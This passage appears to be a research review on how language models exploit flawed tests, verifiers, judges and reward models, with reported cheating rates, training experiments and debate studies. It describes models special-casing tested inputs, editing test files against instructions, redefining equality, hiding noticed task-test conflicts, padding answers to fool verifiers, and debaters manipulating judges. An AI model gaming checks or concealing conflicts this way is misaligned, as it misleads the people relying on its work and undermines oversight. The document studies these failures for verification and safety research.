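Some researchers deliberately use flawed tests to see which models will cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task. "One-off" tasks change one expected output, for example requiring f(2) to be 5 when the task implies 4. "Conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add one that contradicts it. No correct program can pass either kind, so a model that passes has cheated. The models had instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

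GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 cheated on 49% of the conflicting tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. Rates were much lower on one-off versions of self-contained programming puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9%.

Some models special-cased the tested inputs, and others edited the test files despite instructions not to. Some wrote functions that counted their calls and changed the answer on the second one. A few redefined equality so that a value equaled whatever the test compared it with.

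Some of the cheats counted in these rates may have been attempts to repair a test file that could not run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that uses the same benchmark, leaves out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken.

Ozer and Nti (2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*) ran a similar experiment on current models with 20 small Python tasks. In one task, the model had to write a function that recognizes palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required the function to reject the palindrome "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models clearly disclosed the conflict between task and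 test in only 27% of episodes, though their reasoning showed they had noticed it in 95%.

Part of this cheating may reflect unclear instructions. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, no model cheated in 280 further attempts, including those by two additional models. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect. In the earlier experiment by Zhong and colleagues, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating on conflicting puzzles from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. Letting models flag a task for human attention and stop reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

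Unlike these remedies, restricting access to the tests doesn't depend on the advisor's cooperation, which a dishonest advisor need not give. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided this loss. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop a model that special-cases the inputs it reads.

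Rajan's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, also support hiding the tests. Across two recent releases with 129 tasks, Rajan found three hacks, all by an attacker that had read the verifier. But hidden tests still miss requirements that their writers forgot. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming projects, uses a hidden verifier, and Yao and colleagues judged 15 of 28 passing programs wrong, though these came from only two tasks.

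### Why more samples stop helping

A decider can also use one unreliable model as a large pool of advisors by sampling programs until one passes the tests. In 2024 Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this method with imperfect tests. According to Zhang's summary, they found that false acceptances set an upper limit on accuracy that more computing cannot raise.

The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the decider takes the first program that passes. The probability that this program is right is

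p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s],

which does not depend on the number of samples. If p = 20%, s = 10% and c = 0, it is 0.20/0.28, or about 71%. More samples only make it more likely that some program passes:

| Samples allowed | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 5 | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 20 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 29% | 0% |

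A better model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt beats this result without any tests. On hard tasks, sampling can do more harm than good. If p is 1% and s is still 10%, a single sample is right 1% of the time and wrong but accepted 10% of the time. With unlimited samples, the decider accepts a wrong program 91% of the time. If a wrong program is worse than none, the decider should stop sampling early or take no samples at all.

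The ceiling varies from task to task. Zhang points out that a weak suite's errors are systematic, not random. On a task where the model's usual mistake passes, s is close to 1, and only new tests that catch the mistake will help. For verifiers that give a score instead of a yes or no, Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the ceiling depends on how many right answers the verifier still accepts when its threshold is strict enough to exclude almost all wrong ones. Experiments with few samples can't predict this ceiling.

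Repeated attempts with feedback can also change what the model submits. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Fuzzing a verifier before use

Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of awkward inputs to find its bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. The method takes a task with a known answer, makes systematic changes to produce wrong submissions, and runs each one through both the verifier under test and a stricter one. A submission that only the verifier under test accepts is a possible exploit.

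Ray tested small verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs. The mathematics checker accepted an answer if the right number appeared anywhere in the text, even if the final answer was different, and it accepted 83% of wrong submissions. A checker for tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software, checked that the required fields were present but not their values, and it accepted 87%. A program checker that used only visible tests, and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text, accepted 56%.

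The method also shows which repairs work. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the mathematics checker's false-acceptance rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers had no effect on the rate, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors. For programs, ignoring printed text reduced the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests reduced it to zero.

An attacker doesn't need to read a verifier's code to find such bugs. Ray simulated an attacker that drew answers from a fixed collection and saw only whether the verifier accepted them. It found an exploit for the buggy mathematics checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. Hiding the code therefore gives little protection if an advisor can query the verifier freely.

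Existing software gave less dramatic results. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 submissions that Ray counted as wrong, but all ten had the right value and lacked only the required format. Whether accepting them was an error depends on what the decider asked for. Another tool accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so its zero false-acceptance rate is not meaningful.

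Rajan tested the graders of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling numbers or replacing them with invalid values. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted results in which every location was invalid. AI models asked to attack the graders had missed all five flaws because they looked for shortcuts to a passing answer, not for outputs that a grader would fail to inspect.

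Neither technique shows that a verifier is safe against answers built to pass it. Ray's strict verifiers accepted no wrong submissions, but the test covered only the kinds of error Ray thought to generate. A verifier's false acceptance rate can also change when the advisors improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one.

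## Training experiments in which models learn to pass a flawed verifier

Developers often train a language model against the same kind of verifier that a decider would later use to check its answers. If the verifier has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it, which raises the false-acceptance rate s even though the verifier hasn't changed.

### Why training raises the false-acceptance rate

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used training method, GRPO, compares the rewards within each group of answers. The "advantage" of answer i is

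A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then repeats the process with new questions. If all eight answers pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A wrong answer that passes gets the same advantage as a right one.

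Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, uses an exploit 1% of the time and otherwise gives wrong answers that the verifier rejects. Then s, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, is 1/80, or 1.25%. If each round of training doubles the odds of every accepted answer relative to the rejected ones, then after ten rounds about 95% of the model's answers are right, 4.7% are exploits and 0.4% are other wrong answers. The model is far more accurate, but s has risen to 93% because training has removed nearly all the wrong answers that the verifier rejects. On a question where the model never finds the right answer, the same ten rounds raise the share of exploits from 1% to 91%.

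Random verifier errors do not change s, because the model cannot learn to write wrong answers that pass more often if they pass only by chance.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks that the rule gives the right direction for each of those same trains, so a model can pass without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train is eastbound if it has one of several individually named cars.

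Helff and colleagues detected these lists by checking each answer again on a renamed copy of the puzzle. "Train0" might become "t1", while colours and other attributes stayed the same. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of trains fails because the names in it no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one.

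Each model attempted the same 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels, with the same verifier. On the hardest level, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, took the shortcut on 184 puzzles. GPT-5 mini, set to its highest reasoning effort, took it on 59, the full GPT-5 on one, and GPT-4o on none. Dividing these counts by each model's number of wrong answers gives s for the original check: about 76% for GPT-5 nano, 42% for GPT-5 mini, under 1% for GPT-5 and zero for GPT-4o.

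More computation made shortcuts more common. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, although it also solved many more puzzles properly.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because no model trained without it took any. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which weakens the comparison. Two open models known to have had this training, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, also took no shortcuts, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of it than OLMo-3 32B, took 13.

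A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming check, and kept everything else the same. For the copy trained with the original verifier, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept climbing while the renaming check's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The copy trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap. The experiment had only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle.

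The renaming check works because the advisor can't prepare for names it has not seen, just as it can't prepare for random bases in a primality test. It blocks only exploits that depend on names, though. A model could still describe each eastbound train in full ("a red short car followed by a blue long car, or ...") and pass both checks without finding the general rule.

### Weak tests that did little measurable harm

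Zhang ran a similar comparison with the MBPP programming exercises. One group of models trained on 250 exercises with the weak original tests, and the other trained on the same exercises with the extended version's extra tests instead. Each group consisted of five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 400 training steps per run. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, which would count a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on new exercises as acceptable.

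The models trained on weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but they were not better at programming. On 292 new exercises scored with thorough tests, they did 0.20 points worse than the models trained on thorough tests, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The result was therefore within the preregistered margin, as were the results for two other model families. Scoring with thorough tests should, if anything, have favoured the models trained on such tests, which makes the small difference more convincing.

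The models also didn't increasingly favour wrong programs. Among rewarded programs, the share that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and it didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps. This suggests that training mostly preserved mistakes the models were already making. Zhang also found that the untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on nine of the eleven exercises examined. The stable share doesn't show that s was constant, though. In the earlier calculation, s rises from 1.25% to 93% while exploits make up one in 21 accepted answers both before and after training.

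The errors were concentrated in exercises that Zhang had identified beforehand by running sample programs against both sets of tests. On those exercises, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. In an exploratory analysis, models trained on weak tests improved less on new exercises with weak original tests, but that result depended on a few exercises and did not replicate clearly.

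The null result comes from small models and short training runs. Both groups gained less than three points on new MBPP exercises, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when training changes a model much more.

### Training with an exactly known true score

Zhang's extra tests reject some correct programs, so even the stronger verifier only approximates the truth. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where a computer can calculate every answer's true score. The model must explain decisions made by access-control policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block an action. Each decision depends on a context of ten features, such as the user's role, the tool requested and the destination of the data. There are 124,416 possible contexts, few enough for a program to work out the decision in every one.

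The model must name the features that explain a decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision, whatever the values of the other features. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose a policy blocks an action because the user is a guest, the data contains a password and the destination is outside the company. If these three features are the only minimal sufficient set, the right explanation names exactly these three.

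The true score is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision P is the share of named features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall R is the share of such a set that the explanation names, using the best match if there are several sets. Naming the three relevant features scores 1. Naming them along with five irrelevant ones gives P = 3/8 and R = 1, for a score of 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are sufficient gives both explanations full marks, so a model can exploit it by padding its explanations with irrelevant features.

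Arunkumar and colleagues damaged the exact verifier in seven ways. Before training, they audited the damaged verifiers on prepared explanations of known quality. Their main measure was selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as one half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps and measured the model's true score on unseen policies. Every run started from a true score of 0.731.

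| Verifier used for training | Selection error in the audit | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (sufficiency) | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
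| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs. Training on the exact score gave an average score of 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of features named per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Training with the verifier that measured only recall also led to explanations padded with extra features.

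The verifier that checked only the decision passed nearly every answer, because nearly every answer stated the right decision. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from. This explains why this verifier did less harm than the sufficiency verifier, even though it ranked explanations no better than a coin toss. The verifier with a missing rule scored many explanations wrongly but ranked them almost correctly, and training with it worked about as well as training with the exact score.

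The audit therefore predicted the type of failure better than a plain error rate would have. Across 13 runs, the loss in true score was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps that gave a learning signal. When that product was the same, verifiers that scored too high reduced the true score about 2.3 times as much as those that scored too low. However, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relationship after the runs, and its coefficients did not hold in their replication.

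The replication used different software and two model families, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. Training with the sufficiency verifier gave a lower true score than training with the exact one in all ten comparisons, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. The differences ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Numerical precision and the number of parameters trained did not explain why they were smaller. Starting from a better model made the exploit more harmful in one case, increasing the difference from 0.017 to 0.087 when Phi began at 0.764 instead of 0.672.

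Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the models on real public policies. The model trained with the sufficiency verifier still named nearly every feature, but it had the highest overall score because naming everything lowers the score only slightly when most features are relevant. A decider that looked only at that score would have picked the model that had learned the exploit. The experiment only trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on this kind of explanation, so it cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model or on another task.

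### How much verifier error can training tolerate?

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about training with a flawed verifier. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP while deliberately corrupting some test results. In their main experiment, they reversed all the results for a group of answers with probability p. The average score on 90 validation exercises was 89.0% without corruption. It stayed within one percentage point of that for p up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%.

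The formula for advantages helps explain this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so if this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 20%, the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Corrupting the rewards of individual answers is worse, because it can change which answers in a group look best. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results of single answers or single tests lowered the best validation score by about four points, though each variant had only two runs.

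Zhang cites this work for the claim that training tolerates up to 15% noise with little loss. But in the revised paper, Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general threshold. At 20% noise, for instance, the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points. They also redrew the errors each time an exercise came up, so no wrong program passed reliably, and they state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

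*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with such blind spots, using sums of decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning but left the final accuracy about the same. When the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one, s rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, and learning stalled.

Other verifiers had a blind spot for a trigger word and accepted any answer containing it. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like Python code and then invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the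 trigger tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers at the start of training. How often the trigger appears at the start also matters, because a rare trigger associated with bad answers may disappear before the model learns to use it.

The verifier's initial error rate, s, was a poor predictor of how much it would harm training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with a lower s than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. The model appears to have learned from the one-sided errors to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

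Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that, under random errors, the speed of learning is proportional to J = 1 − s − c, where s is the false-acceptance rate and c is the false-rejection rate. If s and c both stay at 20% throughout training, J stays at 0.6. J reaches zero when s = 1 − c, at which point the verifier's verdicts also give a decider no information. If the model learns an exploit and s climbs to 100%, J is at most zero, whatever its starting value.

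In the experiments with decimal sums, using an exact verifier for one step in ten mostly prevented learning from stalling, but preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the model still used the exploit, combining the trigger with correct reasoning, and s still rose to 100%.

Studies also disagree about false rejections. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems with random errors of both kinds and concluded that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances. Their fitted formulas support this only weakly. With a 50% error rate of one kind and none of the other, the larger model's formula predicts final accuracy about two points lower under false rejections than under false acceptances, but the smaller model's formula predicts it about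 four points higher. The researchers ran each setting only once. The larger model's formula also predicts that a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers will produce accuracy about seven points higher than a perfect verifier, a result the researchers say to treat with caution.

False rejections can still hurt training in practice. *TinyV* (2025) audited a real mathematics checker, and Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in the audit were right. This is a share of rejections, so it is not the same as c. Repairing the errors raised average accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%.

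A model can often learn to get around a verifier's systematic false rejections. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at the math problems. This kind of workaround is impossible if the verifier rejects every right answer to a question, whatever the answer's form.

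These design differences explain most of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues and Mitsuhashi and colleagues used random errors, so their models had nothing to exploit. Egashira and colleagues made some errors depend on the answer, so their models could learn to cause them. Random errors can still do harm, however. In the access-control experiment, misreading each feature 15% of the time did almost as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, partly because with ten features it corrupts about 80% of explanations.

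Zhang's result shows that a systematic error need not cause much damage either, probably because each weak test suite accepted different wrong programs, so no single trick worked everywhere. On one exercise, all 55 accepted programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. By contrast, padding, listing labels and writing "python" work on almost every question, so each success makes the model more likely to use the same exploit on the next one. This explanation is an inference from comparing the studies, since no experiment has varied only how many questions an exploit works on.

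### Could a whole pool learn the same exploit?

If ten advisors have all trained against one verifier, they may have learned to exploit it in the same way. None of these studies directly measures whether this happens. One way to test it would be to train models from several families against the same flawed verifier, and compare how often they submit the same wrong answer, and how often that answer passes, before and after training.

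The closest evidence comes from models that separately learned the same type of exploit. In the replication by Arunkumar and colleagues, the sufficiency verifier led both Qwen and Phi to pad their explanations. In all five runs of Zhang's experiment, the same 13 exercises were among the 20 with the most wrongly rewarded programs, but the runs all started from the same model. However, the two models trained with a verifier biased against English learned different ways to pass it.

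Models that share a type of exploit may still submit different wrong answers. Two models may pad an explanation with different features, for example, and a decider that compares the explanations can at least detect that they differ. In the train puzzles, however, any two correct lists of the eastbound trains are the same, so nine advisors that list labels would agree with one another and pass the original check every time. This shared exploit defeats a decider that has neither an honest majority nor a trusted fallback.

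Training can also reduce h, the number of honest advisors. A model that has learned to list labels no longer counts as honest on hard puzzles, even if nobody intended it to deceive. If every advisor in the pool was trained against the same flawed verifier, the pool may have no honest advisor left for hard questions.

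## Experiments with human judges, model judges and reward models

Many questions have no test suite or exact checker, so a person or a language model has to serve as the verifier. The closest direct test of the one-honest-advisor guarantee is a debate between two advisors, an honest one who argues for the right answer and a dishonest one who argues for a wrong answer. The judge must choose between them.

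In such a forced choice, the false-acceptance rate s and the false-rejection rate c are equal, because a judge who accepts the wrong answer has also rejected the right one. A judge who guesses is wrong half the time. The debate theorems assume the judge always names the right winner at the end, so the guarantee needs an error rate close to zero.

### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each pair had one true and one false statement of similar length. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Each human judge picked the statement they thought was true, read one debate and picked again. About half of the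 judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

In the main experiment, which had 92 judges, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, a statistically significant improvement. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Those four were 4.3% of all the judges, or about 11% of the 38 who had been right at first. Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 35 were still wrong after the debate.

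After the debate, the judges gave 53 right verdicts out of 92, an error rate of 42.4%. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The debate clearly improved their answers, but their accuracy before it was below chance.

Judges did worse with a single advisor. In a second experiment, one copy of the model argued for either the true or the false statement, and 80 judges could question it. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, and 22.5% of the judges switched from right to wrong, about five times the rate in the debates. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. An honest opponent therefore seems to prevent many switches from right to wrong, though it doesn't make the final verdict reliable.

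A decider could accept only confident verdicts and send the rest to a trusted fallback. Across their main experiment and a similar one with group discussion, Carro and colleagues found that 75% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts. But only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so the decider would send the other 72% to the fallback. A quarter of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

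In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which Carro and colleagues had not done. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One language model argued that the culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had also found suspicious. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent facts. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

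The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win half of the plain debates would therefore win about 59% if only it used a trick, and about 41% if only its opponent did. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the experiment had too few judges to confirm the effect of any single trick.

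Liu and colleagues showed people a manipulated debate only if it had moved the verdict of at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and had moved none away from it. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate of the effect of ordinary rhetoric. They are more relevant to the guarantee, because a dishonest advisor could screen its own arguments in the same way.

Judges who noticed the manipulation resisted it better. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But those 88 may have been more careful readers in general.

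Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right only about half the time overall, but 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some or all of the gap may reflect which stories were harder.

The two experiments seem to reach opposite conclusions about human judges, mainly because they make different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared each judge's verdict with that judge's earlier guess, while Liu and colleagues compared manipulated debates with plain ones. Debate could make people more accurate than their first guesses and still leave them open to manipulation. In both experiments, judges who heard one truthful and one untruthful side chose the untruthful one more than 40% of the time.

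Research on persuasion is harder to apply to the guarantee. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that larger and more capable Claude models are more persuasive. Persuasion studies often measure how far people change their opinions on contested questions, such as what a government should do. These studies show how much influence an advisor can have, but s has no meaning on a question without a right answer. Even on a factual question, a more persuasive advisor lowers the judge's error rate if it argues for the truth. The guarantee depends on whether a liar can argue for a false answer more persuasively than an honest advisor can argue for the true one.

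### Model judges and their critics

A judge can also be a language model, usually weaker than the models it judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five combinations of advisor and judge on tasks with checkable answers, three on 976 programming problems and two on the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also labelled solutions after hearing only from the proposer.

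Elasky and colleagues report errors as shares of all verdicts. Dividing these shares by the share of solutions that were wrong gives approximate values of s. This assumes that the share of wrong solutions was the same with and without a critic, which is least certain for the first and last rows.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | s without a critic | s with a critic | Wrong solutions the critic endorsed |
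|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 38% | 43% | 37% |

The critic lowered s substantially in the first three combinations and not at all in the last two. With a critic, the judge rejected at most 5% of right solutions in the first four combinations and about 12% in the last. Even in the best case, it accepted more than a fifth of the wrong solutions.

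The critic also contributed to these errors. It was allowed to agree with the proposer, and it endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions. In those cases the pool contained no honest advisor. Because the proposer and the critic were copies of one model, many of these endorsements were probably shared errors. In the first three combinations, the judge's overall performance closely matched the critic's, so a better critic might have lowered s further.

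Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful combinations from the others. The critic had to be better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was without a critic, and the judge had to check the critic's objection, not just summarise it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Another language model classified the judges' behaviour and no human checked its labels, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages. Five combinations are also too few to establish a general rule.

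Later rounds of argument made little difference. In the three successful combinations, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the opening statements. A decider could therefore get nearly all the benefit from a single criticism.

These results appear to conflict with those of Carro and colleagues, who found little benefit for model judges. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Their stronger judges had probably learned most of the facts in training, whereas Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, so a critic's objection could give it new information.

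The tasks also differ in what a judge can check. A critic of a program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input, but a judge reading about the history of supersonic flight has to decide which debater's facts to believe. The debaters differed too. Carro and colleagues always assigned one of them the false statement, while the critic in the other experiment could choose its position. The choice of baseline does not explain the conflict, because in the three successful combinations debate also reduced errors compared with showing the judge only the solution. Task, prior knowledge and debater strategy all remain possible explanations, because no experiment varied them one at a time.

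### Using several judges

Carro and colleagues also grouped their human judges in threes after the fact and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%.

This is close to the gain expected from independent judges. In the three experiments the groups came from, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such judges err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. By the same calculation, a majority vote would need more than 150 judges to be right 99% of the time, and their errors would have to be independent on every question.

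Discussion in small groups did not make the human judges more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% just before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a panel needs the trusted fallback just after discussing a question.

Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven model judges and instructed each judge to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic. Going from three to seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 made no significant difference. This was partly due to the design, because half of the panels had a majority instructed to hold the false belief, and most judges kept the belief they were given. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that already had a correct majority gave up right answers.

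Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models became slightly less accurate. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, such a judge abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

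### How optimisation turns a judge's bias into an exploit

Asking people to judge every answer would make training too slow, so developers often use a reward model instead. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to score single answers in a way that predicts their choices. In the usual method, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

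1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A two-point lead corresponds to an 88% probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. If people tend to prefer long answers even when they are no better, the reward model learns to add points for length. A bias that varied between judges then becomes a fixed error in how the model scores every answer.

Searching harder for high-scoring answers can make the chosen answer worse. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right and one in 1,000 is an exploit. The reward model scores exploits highest, then right answers, then ordinary wrong ones. If a decider samples n answers and takes the one with the highest score, its choice is right with probability 0.999^n − 0.799^n, the chance that the sample contains a right answer but no exploit.

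| Answers sampled | Chosen answer is right | Chosen answer is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 24 | 97% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 95% |

The average score of the chosen answer rises with each row of the table, but accuracy peaks at about 24 samples, so a decider that sees only the score cannot tell when to stop sampling. Training has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

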